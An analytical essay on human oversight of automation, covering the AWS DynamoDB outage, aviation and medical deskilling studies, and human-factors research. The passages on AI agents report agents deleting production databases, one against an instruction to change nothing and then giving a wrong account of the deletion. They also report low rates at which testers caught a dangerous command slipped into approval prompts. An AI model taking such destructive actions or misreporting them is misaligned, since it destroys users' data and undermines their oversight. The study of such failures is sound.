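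One program, the Planner, checks which machines are healthy and regularly writes a new plan for sharing requests among them. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans to the DNS records. The copies run independently in separate locations, so that the work can continue if one of them fails. On 19 October two of them collided:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
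2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of these to every record.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, so nothing stopped it.
4. The second Enactor was now running its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was in use again, and this removed every address from the main record.

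Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which process acts first. No hardware had failed. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

### Fourteen hours of recovery

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The record empties, and programs can no longer open new connections to DynamoDB in the region |
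| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS record as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools that the engineers need |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information, but customers still cannot start new virtual servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the software that manages the servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | That software is working again, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
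| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects a fault in the checks that decide which machines receive traffic |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic response to those checks |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start virtual servers normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

The trouble after 2:25 came from a program that manages the physical servers that host AWS customers' virtual servers. The program holds a lease on each physical server, which expires unless the program checks in with that server every few minutes. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired over more than two and a half hours. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

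When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added another to the queue, so the program made no progress. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, and the engineers moved carefully to avoid making the problem worse. They tried several remedies before they found that restarting selected machines emptied the queues.

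The backlog caused the 6:52 problem. New servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed their health checks. Each time, the automation removed healthy machines from service and then put them back. The engineers switched off this automatic response, which returned all the healthy machines to use.

### How far AWS's engineers were out of the loop

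The engineers were completely out of the loop in the sense that they took no part in the routine DNS updates and could not have watched the Enactors collide and stepped in. But their response showed little sign of the usual weaknesses of out-of-the-loop supervisors. The failure was obvious because systems that needed DynamoDB could no longer connect to it, and AWS's teams began investigating at once. They took 50 minutes to find the source and another hour and three-quarters to complete the repair, partly because some of their own tools had failed too. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators also lost a tool when they most needed it, but they did not know it had failed.

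In the later stages, the engineers look more like skilled people coping with something new. Even an engineer who had managed server leases by hand for years would probably never have seen so many expire together. Unlike the crew of flight 447, the engineers had hours, and they could restart some machines and watch the result before going on to others. At 9:36 they overrode automation that was doing harm, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had overridden automation that was working.

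AWS's account supports only limited conclusions, because it is the company's own and does not describe what any individual engineer saw or thought. It may also leave out mistakes that engineers made during the 50 minutes.

After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before using them again. It also promised to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, to better control incoming work when queues are long, and to add a new set of tests for the lease software's recovery. These are all changes to software, and none covers how engineers practise for a failure that has no procedure.

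### An engineer, an agent and a deleted database

AWS's programs followed fixed rules. An AI agent is a program built on a language model. Given a short instruction, it works through many steps and can use tools, for example to edit files or run commands. It can take over all four stages of a task, from gathering information to acting. Its supervisor can approve each action in advance, watch and interrupt, or look at the result afterwards.

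Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost his course platform on 26 February 2026 while supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He published a timeline on his blog alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and gave more detail in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Both accounts are his own, but he is unusually frank about his mistakes.

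Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases according to a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the description as not yet built. Grigorev had just changed laptops, and his state file was still on the old one.

| What the agent did | What Grigorev saw and did |
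|---|---|
| Recommended a separate Terraform project for his new website | Overruled it, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing parts of the existing system |
| Listed about a hundred items to create, and started creating them | Expected five or six. He stopped the agent and asked why |
| Answered that Terraform had no record of anything existing | Realised that the state file was on his old laptop |
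| Began deleting the duplicates it had just created | Told it not to touch the live system and to show him the list first, then went to copy the state file from the old laptop |
| Unpacked his copy and replaced the new state file with the old one | Pointed the agent to the copy, thinking the deletions had finished, and did not notice the replacement |
| Proposed a single "destroy" command, as cleaner than deleting items one by one | Thought this made sense and let it go ahead |
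| Ran the command, which deleted everything in the old state file | Found that the course website would not load |

All this took about an hour. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. AWS still had a hidden copy, which it restored 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the incident to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

Grigorev teaches Terraform, so faded skill does not explain the error. He caught the first problem almost immediately but then missed one step, and from then on his understanding of the system was wrong. Deleting everything in the state file made sense as long as the file listed only the duplicates. He said that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the old file into that folder and then run the command, because he knew exactly what it would do. Bainbridge saw the same advantage in running a process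 by hand.

Grigorev had turned off the prompts that ask the user to approve each action, but leaving them on might not have saved the database. The agent had told him about the command that deleted it and he had accepted it, so he would probably have approved a prompt for it too. A prompt to replace the state file would have been more likely to prevent the deletion, if he had read it. Terraform's own confirmation step, which lists everything it is about to delete, would also have been more likely to prevent it, but according to his timeline the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that step.

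Afterwards, Grigorev stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs each command himself. He protected the database against deletion, stored backups independently of it, and set up a nightly test that restores a backup. He kept his live and test systems in the same AWS account because separating them seemed too much work for one person. He does not blame the agent, and he still uses it because it saves him so much time.

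Other supervisors have had no such chance to intervene. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* recounts how an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. The hosting company, whose system had not asked for confirmation, later recovered the data. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit wiped a user's database despite an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) quotes the user as saying that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, because it was wrong. Supervisors often learn about an agent's work from the agent itself. Grigorev, too, had relied on his agent to tell him which items were duplicates.

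### How often people check what agents do

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

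In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with an AI agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it followed 50 or more prompts. This drop is what one would expect from complacency, and it appeared within a single session.

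The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people guarding their own databases may do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the gap is large, and people would have to behave very differently outside the experiment to close it. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they are left with the rarest and most serious decisions.

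Users approve plans less readily than single commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. They may often do so because they want something different, not because they have found a danger. But a programmer can judge from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, while a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous twenty.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops.

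Anthropic interprets this as a shift, with experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure whether people step in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and they also did so because the agent was slow or doing too much. Someone can steer an agent often and still miss a critical command, as Grigorev did. Close watching also becomes less realistic as turns lengthen. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

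*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, and about 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. In another 45.7 percent, they pushed back once the agent had stopped, for example by correcting it or reporting that something did not work. Programmers evidently do much of their supervising after the agent has acted. This suits a program they can test and revise, but it does not help when the agent has permanently deleted something.

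In 41 percent of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the user kept, which is known as vibe coding. Vibe coding's share of sessions grew from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent about eight months later. Vibe coders kept 65 percent of the agent's output, compared with 56 percent for users who wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether vibe coders got better output or checked it less. Their security scan suggests that they checked it less, but does not settle the question. Vibe coding introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line kept as people did when they wrote the code themselves. The programmers were early adopters who knew their logs would be public, so others may check even less.

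Some developers say they approve code they do not fully understand. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents and deal with their interruptions agreed more strongly that they did this. The survey cannot show which came first. Asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66 percent mentioned reliability, and 59 percent wanted limits on what an agent could do, a view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. One developer wanted to set those limits "without having to supervise every action."

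### Doctors' unaided performance after using AI

None of these studies measured whether programmers could still do the work without an agent. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have looked for the kind of skill loss that airlines worry about in their pilots.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works, but the degree of automation is low because the doctor still moves the camera and makes every decision. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

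Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the software's introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

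The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The reasons for the examinations also differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a longer trend could explain the result, and that all the data come from one country. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

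If the fall was real, the doctors may have searched less carefully after getting used to the software's help on other days, rather than lost skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Less careful searching would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but in the meantime it would be just as bad for patients examined without the software.

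A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a related but easier measure.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
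|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. Among the experienced doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher. The interval includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret because its members were still learning throughout the trial and three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

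The results may differ because the doctors relied on the software to different degrees. The software did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results even while they were using it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The Norwegian study is the stronger of the two because it followed each doctor for longer and planned its measurements in advance. Together, the studies show that a decline can follow the use of AI, but not that it normally does.

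### Endsley's ironies of AI

In 2023 Endsley argued that AI has all the problems Bainbridge described and adds some of its own. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* lists five:

1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases and to know when to use it.
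5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

Much of the argument is that systems that learn from data are opaque. Engineers can read the rules in a conventional controller, but these systems have no such list, and even their developers may not know which features of a situation they respond to. Users have to learn their limits from experience, often get them wrong, and may have to start again when the system changes.

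Endsley also questioned whether a person's judgement is an independent safeguard. People tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence that fits it, so an error by the AI can become an error by the person checking it. Fluent language makes this worse because it removes the usual signs of doubt, such as a missing source or conflicting data.

The first irony is out of date. Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information it held and predict likely next words, and that generative AI arguably could not solve novel problems. By 2026, according to research cited by Baumann and colleagues, agents were completing about half of the programming tasks that take people 12 hours, which requires more than rephrasing. She also expected noisy sensor data to cause AI serious difficulty in driving. That claim is largely outdated given Waymo's injury record on city streets,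 although its cars' trouble with closed freeway lanes supports her view that unusual situations are the hard part. She concluded that AI would not take over tasks completely, but it has now taken over the driving in robotaxis.

The other four ironies do not depend on AI being weak, and three of them imply more trouble as it improves. The approval data fit the third irony well. A poor agent would make mistakes often enough that its users would keep reading the approval prompts.

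Opacity explains less of what happened to Grigorev. He only needed to know that a file had changed, which any engineer could have understood without knowing how the language model worked. The fifth irony fits better, because the agent gave a tidy reason for its last command and he found it convincing. But plain language had also helped him earlier that evening. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who could not ask their alarm system why it was silent, he could ask why there were so many new items, and he got a correct answer straight away.

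### Users who could never do the task themselves

Grigorev, like a pilot or a plant operator, was an expert supervising work he could have done himself. Many people who use generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, do not have that expertise. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that researchers established the classical effects of automation, including the lumberjack effect, only with trained operators in bounded domains. Generative AI automates all four stages at once, on almost any subject, for nearly a billion people, most of whom have no training in using it. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the old effects persist, grow stronger or change.

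Their caution is justified, because several of the older ideas rest on assumptions that may not hold here. Skill can fade only if the person once had it. A takeover requires someone who can resume the work, but a shop owner who asks an agent to build a website may not be able to code. The lumberjack effect is hard to apply to someone who could never have done much of the work without the agent. Failures can also be hard to recognise. A reactor operator eventually finds out that the core is damaged, but someone who receives a plausible wrong answer about tax law may never learn that it was wrong.

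Complacency seems more likely to carry over, since the professional testers who approved dangerous commands behaved much as studies of complacency would predict. But those testers knew how to program. An untrained user might be more cautious with an unfamiliar command, or might approve it because they don't understand it, and we cannot tell which from Anthropic's experiment.

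## Wickens's 1995 argument for designing for the unexpected

Many of the designs that misled people in these accidents worked well on ordinary days. While the alarm software was running, FirstEnergy's operators could assume the grid was fine if their screens showed no alarms, and the valve light at Three Mile Island was normally accurate. In 1995 Christopher Wickens, then a psychologist at the University of Illinois, argued that designers should expect this, because the design that best supports routine work is rarely the best for unexpected events. When the two conflict, he thought, designers should give unexpected events much more weight than their share of operating time.

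Wickens made this conceptual argument in an eight-page conference paper. He based it mainly on experiments with aircraft displays and mentioned a few accidents without analysing them. He covered more of the evidence in a lecture earlier that year, published in AGARD's *Situation Awareness* (1996), the proceedings of a symposium held by a NATO research group.

### Hazards around the aircraft

Wickens estimates that for perhaps 95 to 99 percent of a flight, the pilot's navigation task is to stay on a planned path. The best display for this is a "tunnel in the sky", which draws the path ahead as a tunnel seen from the cockpit. The pilot steers through it and sees any deviation at once.

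The pilot occasionally needs to know about a mountain to one side or an aircraft behind, and the tunnel view shows neither. Widening the view fits more of the world onto the same screen but distorts where things appear to be. The pilot can locate hazards more easily on a zoomed-out map seen from above.

In *Perspective Displays and Frame-of-Reference*, a thesis that Wickens supervised, Prevett (1994) tested both uses. Forty pilots flew simulated approaches to a runway, eight with each of five displays: a view from the cockpit, views from outside the aircraft at three distances, and a pair of flat maps showing the scene from above and from the side. Pilots with the cockpit view stayed closest to the path horizontally, and they and the pilots with flat maps stayed closest vertically.

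At one point in each flight the screen went blank and the pilot answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half were about directions relative to the aircraft, such as left or right, and the display made no significant difference to the answers. The other half used compass directions. On these, pilots with the cockpit view did worst and those with the middle-distance outside view did best, and no other difference between displays was reliable. After the flights, the pilots were asked to place the hills and other features on a blank map. They did so badly that the results could not be used to compare the displays, and some refused because they would only have been guessing.

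These results support the trade-off, though less broadly than Wickens stated it. In *Exploring the Dimensions of Egocentricity in Aircraft Navigation Displays*, Wickens and Prevett (1995) generalised the trade-off into a model in which displays closer to the pilot's own viewpoint are better for guidance and more detached ones are better for awareness.

Nothing unexpected happened in Prevett's experiment, however. The pilots answered the same eight questions on every flight, so after the first flight they knew what to look out for. In his AGARD lecture, Wickens warned that repeated questions about terrain could lead pilots to spend their time memorising it. The experiment measured knowledge that would be useful in an emergency. Pilots with that knowledge might plausibly cope better with a surprise, but the experiment did not test this.

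### Automated systems and tasks

Wickens saw the same conflict in how people follow automated systems. When an autopilot behaves normally, a pilot mostly needs to know its current mode and the next one, which a few letters on a panel can show. When it does something odd, the pilot needs to know why, and that takes a much more elaborate display. In routine work people reason from causes to effects, but after a failure they have to reason from the effects back to a cause, and there may be many possible causes.

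The lecture cites the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have confused two autopilot modes and set a descent of about 3,000 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of about 3 degrees. Wickens also drew on simulator experiments by Nadine Sarter and David Woods with airline pilots who were qualified on automated aircraft. Most could set up the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route, for normal operations. But when the experimenters put it into an unusual, though possible, state, a substantial number did not understand what it was doing.

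The remaining conflict concerns which tasks the crew has done, which it still has to do and in what order, and who is responsible for each. Checklists are excellent for this in routine work and for simple faults. But if several things fail together, the crew may have to leave the planned sequence or divide the work differently, and following the list blindly can make the situation worse. Wickens admitted that researchers had studied this area less than the others.

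The conflict is clearest in navigation displays, because one picture cannot show both a close view ahead and a wide view all round. In automated systems, the conflict is partly over screen space and design effort, and sometimes it hardly exists. A monitor that warned FirstEnergy's operators that their alarm software had failed would not have made their ordinary work harder. When a safeguard interferes so little with routine work, it is more likely to be missing because nobody thought of the failure than because of a trade-off.

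### Weighting a design by cost instead of time

Wickens objected to giving a new cockpit display a single score that weights routine and unexpected situations only by how often they occur. If 95 percent of flying is routine, 95 percent of that score would depend on routine performance. This ignores how much more serious the consequences of a failure are when the situation is unexpected.

Prevett quotes figures from 1990 in which approach and landing took up 3 percent of flight time but accounted for 47 percent of accidents. The accident rate per hour was therefore nearly 30 times as high in this phase as in the rest of the flight. Landing is not an unexpected event, but a score weighted by time would give only 3 percent of its weight to the phase in which nearly half of all accidents happened.

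Wickens gave no figures for cost, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the unexpected takes up 5 hours in every 100. Poor support costs 1 unit per hour in routine work and 100 units per hour in the unexpected. The routine hours then cost 95 units and the unexpected hours 500, so the unexpected carries 500 of 595 units, or 84 percent. In general, if *p* is the unexpected's share of the time and *k* is the ratio between the two hourly costs, its share of the total cost is:

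*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

| Share of time that is unexpected | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 100 | Cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

If the unexpected takes up 5 percent of the time, it accounts for more than half of the cost once the cost ratio exceeds 19. At different points in the paper, Wickens put the routine at anywhere from 90 to 99 percent of the time. With a cost ratio of 100, the unexpected accounts for 92 percent of the cost if the routine takes up 90 percent of the time, but 50 percent if it takes up 99 percent.

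For a rare failure, even 1 percent is far too high. If a pilot flies for 10,000 hours and meets one four-minute emergency, the cost ratio would have to be about 150,000 for those minutes to account for half of the total cost. A ratio that large is not absurd when the emergency can destroy an airliner, but the argument depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is.

The choice of design depends on how much each design changes the costs, so it can't be settled by showing that unexpected events account for a large share of the total. In the 595-unit example, a display that halved the routine cost would save 47.5 units. If it also raised the cost of unexpected events by 10 percent, it would add 50 units, for a net increase of 2.5.

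### Estimating the cost ratio

Most unexpected events end harmlessly, so calculating the ratio requires multiplying the cost of a crash by the extra chance of a crash that poor support creates. Suppose, for illustration, that poor support wastes $100 of fuel in a routine hour and that a crash costs $200 million. If poor support raises the chance of a crash by 1 in 10,000 during an unexpected hour, the expected cost of that hour is $20,000 and the ratio is 200. If it raises the chance by one in a million, the expected cost is $200 and the ratio is 2. If 5 percent of hours are unexpected, they account for 91 percent of the total expected cost when the ratio is 200 and about 10 percent when it is 2.

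The argument therefore depends on a small probability that is very hard to measure, because accident records contain too few cases for most designs. Brooker (2007), in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, wrote that safety analysts in air traffic management must base their assessments on statistically incomplete evidence.

Simulators can produce more cases, but a given event surprises each pilot only once. In a later talk for NASA, Wickens said that people respond particularly badly to the first failure because it is totally unexpected, so a second trial with the same pilot doesn't measure the same response. Researchers can also miss serious problems when samples are small. If one pilot in ten would mishandle an emergency with a certain display, there is a 43 percent chance that none of the eight pilots in a test will do so. Researchers can pool experiments to get a larger sample,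 as Wickens, Hooey and colleagues did in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (2009) to study how often pilots fail to notice unexpected events.

Incident reports are another source. Before flight 447, 13 flights had lost their speed readings and ended safely, but they showed that crews were not using the procedure meant to protect them. None of these sources will give a precise ratio, but a designer may not need one. It is often enough to know whether the ratio is well above or below the point at which the preferred design changes.

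### Testing ordinary operators by surprise

Wickens thought a system was most vulnerable when one of its less able operators faced an unexpected event. He wanted evaluators to include such operators in tests, surprise them, and give the results more weight than the small share of operating time taken up by such situations would suggest.

Test pilots practise plenty of failures during certification flights, but they know the failures are coming because they are in the flight plan. They are also highly skilled, so a display may pass because an expert who is expecting a fault can work around the display's weaknesses. The manufacturer learns little about what a tired or mediocre crew would do. Airlines come closer to testing responses to the unexpected when they put ordinary crews through realistic simulated trips with unannounced problems, but Wickens noted that the lessons rarely reached the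 people who design aircraft.

Averages can hide the same weakness. *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise* (Wickens, 2001) notes that most research on attention analyses typical behaviour, while accidents often begin with surprising, atypical events. If nine pilots respond in two seconds and a tenth never responds, the average recorded time is an excellent two seconds because it excludes the tenth pilot.

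Wickens said that surprise probably harms weak operators more than strong ones, though he offered no data. That seems fair, but skilled people are vulnerable too. Someone who has used a reliable system for years has had more time to stop expecting it to fail, and Alexey Grigorev deleted his own database with a tool he taught. A good test would therefore also surprise experienced users who are used to the system.

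### Four design options

For navigation displays, Wickens described four ways to deal with the conflict.

A compromise display shows the scene from behind and above the aircraft, as if from a camera on a tether. It includes more of the surroundings than the cockpit view and still gives some sense of the path ahead. Wickens thought it adequate for both purposes, but in Prevett's experiment, pilots followed the path less accurately with this middle-distance outside view than with the cockpit view.

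A dual display shows the tunnel and the map at the same time. It takes up scarce cockpit space, and the pilot has to look back and forth and translate between the two pictures, for example to work out where a mountain on the map should appear in the forward view. Drawing a wedge on the map to mark what the forward view covers makes this translation easier.

**A sequential display** saves space by showing the two pictures on one screen at different times. The pilot then has to remember one picture while looking at the other, and with more than a handful of pictures, finding the right one becomes a task in itself. The screen may also switch between a map turning around a fixed aircraft and an aircraft turning on a fixed map, which is dangerous if the pilot forgets which is in use. Wickens did not list a further difficulty with unexpected hazards, which is that if the pilot chooses the picture,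 a pilot who does not suspect a hazard has no reason to switch to the one that would reveal it.

**Automating the routine** is the most radical option. The autopilot follows the path, and the designer devotes the display to awareness, even though this makes the display worse for flying by hand. Wickens attached two conditions. The operator must keep some active choice in navigation, at least occasionally, and designers must always assume that the automation could fail, whatever the manufacturer promises.

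The conditions are sensible, but they do not remove the main weakness of this option. If the autopilot fails, the pilot has to fly by hand with a display poorly suited to it, and perhaps with little recent practice. Fully meeting the condition about failure would require keeping a good guidance display available, which brings back the problem of space.

Active choice is also difficult to guarantee. Under design guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designers should automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. Taken literally, this would rule out most autopilots, since they exist to reduce the pilot's involvement in steering. Wickens suggested having pilots choose the route, or at least approve it. But approving requires much less of a person than choosing, and the professional testers who accepted dangerous commands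 from an AI agent were also approving actions.

### Overtrust and active choice

In the AGARD lecture, Wickens argued for active choice because of what he termed "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity". He attributed this to complacency and memory. He also called complacency overtrust, citing his earlier paper on situation awareness and trust in automation, and thought it especially likely to hide a failure that develops gradually. Memory matters because people remember a change better if they chose it than if they watched someone or something else make it. Wickens later added faded skill as a third part of the idea.

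This distinction matters for design. A pilot may distrust an autopilot and watch it constantly, yet still have trouble remembering what it has done because he made none of the decisions. Letting him choose the route might help him remember, but warning him that the autopilot might fail would not.

In later slides for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Wickens also distinguished trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and noted that the two are often only weakly correlated. People with too much to do will use automation they distrust, and people who enjoy a task may do it themselves even if they trust the machine. Evaluators who want to know whether operators will catch a failure therefore have to watch what the operators check, because the results of a trust questionnaire may be misleading.

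## Whether more automation makes its failures worse

Wickens's case for keeping operators involved depends on the lumberjack effect, an experimentally testable prediction that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens chose the name because taller trees fall harder.

This claim is stronger than the older one that people who watch a process respond worse than people who run it. It implies, for example, that if the software fails, an operator who relied on it to diagnose faults and choose remedies will cope worse than one who relied on it only for diagnosis. The shape of the relationship also matters, because designers can automate a great deal at little risk if operators' response to failures barely worsens until the automation does almost everything, but not if it worsens with every step.

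### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included process control, air traffic control, managing unmanned aircraft and operating a simulated robotic arm.

They first ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work lowest. No experiment compared automation that had little authority at a later stage with automation that had a lot at an earlier stage, so they never had to decide which was more automated.

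They then used statistical significance to rank the results, because few of the experiments had reported how large their effects were. One system ranked above another if people did significantly better with it, and the two tied if the difference was not significant. A large difference therefore counted the same as a barely significant one.

To compare the two rankings, they used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether the more automated one also had the better result:

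τ = (*C* − *D*) / *N*

Here *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated system did better, *D* the number in which it did worse, and *N* the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs. If the more automated system did worse in five of them and better in one, tau is (1 − 5) / 6, or −.67. Tau ranges from −1, when every increase in automation made the result worse, to 1, when every increase improved it.

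Tau needs a correction when systems tie. Suppose the most automated of three systems beats the other two, which tie. The more automated system does better in two of the three pairs, and the usual correction gives a tau of .82. With so few systems in each experiment, tau can take only a few values, and an experiment with two systems and a significant difference always gives 1 or −1.

Finally, the team averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero. Every experiment had the same weight, however many people had taken part.

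| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported *p* (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

The first result, that more automation helped while it worked, is solid and unsurprising. The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from the second and third results, which are much less secure.

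The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only deviations in the predicted direction. Researchers can defend this when they have made the prediction beforehand, as these had, but it halves the *p* value. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that more automation helps people cope with failures, would give about .06 for return to manual control and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

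The result for situation awareness is borderline even on a one-tailed test, with a test statistic of 1.809 against a 5 percent threshold of 1.812 for 11 experiments. The workload figure looks like a mistake, because the published test statistic of 1.284 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed *p* of about .11.

The result for return to manual control comes from nine experiments, a count that the paper's critical values confirm. Those values are thresholds for a 10 percent test, although the asterisks in the same table mark results below 5 percent. Five of the nine experiments found that more automation made the takeover worse, three found almost no relationship, and one found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. The taus range from −1 to .33, so one or two more experiments could change the average noticeably.

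### A boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and her colleagues then looked for conditions that strengthened the trade-off. They selected six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and the correlation with performance after a return to manual control fell to −.90.

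They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to automation's failures once it chooses for them. The likely reason, which Wickens gave in 1995, is that people remember what they have chosen better than what they have watched. Automation can inform operators freely, but operators who may have to take over should stay involved in decisions.

The boundary is plausible, but the −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control. Their taus were −.82 and −1, and both came from the Berlin laboratory of Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis. The finding is best treated as a hypothesis that two related experiments support.

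The team also wrote that each increase in automation seems to add some risk, which contradicted earlier advice that a medium degree of automation was best. But the team acknowledged that ranks show only whether results get better or worse, not whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students. In those four, the correlations between the degree of automation and routine performance were −.82, 0, 0 and 1. The three that measured situation awareness found no relationship between it and the degree of automation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, had measured a return to manual control, and it found no effect,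 so the evidence that more automation makes takeovers worse came entirely from students.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect using data from a more realistic setting. In 2002, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had put licensed nuclear operators through scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant.

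Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators carry out the steps of a written procedure. Each crew did one scenario by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation. The fault was close to the one at Three Mile Island:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve in the same line.
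2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or a pump trip, brought the relief system into use. With one valve stuck, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.
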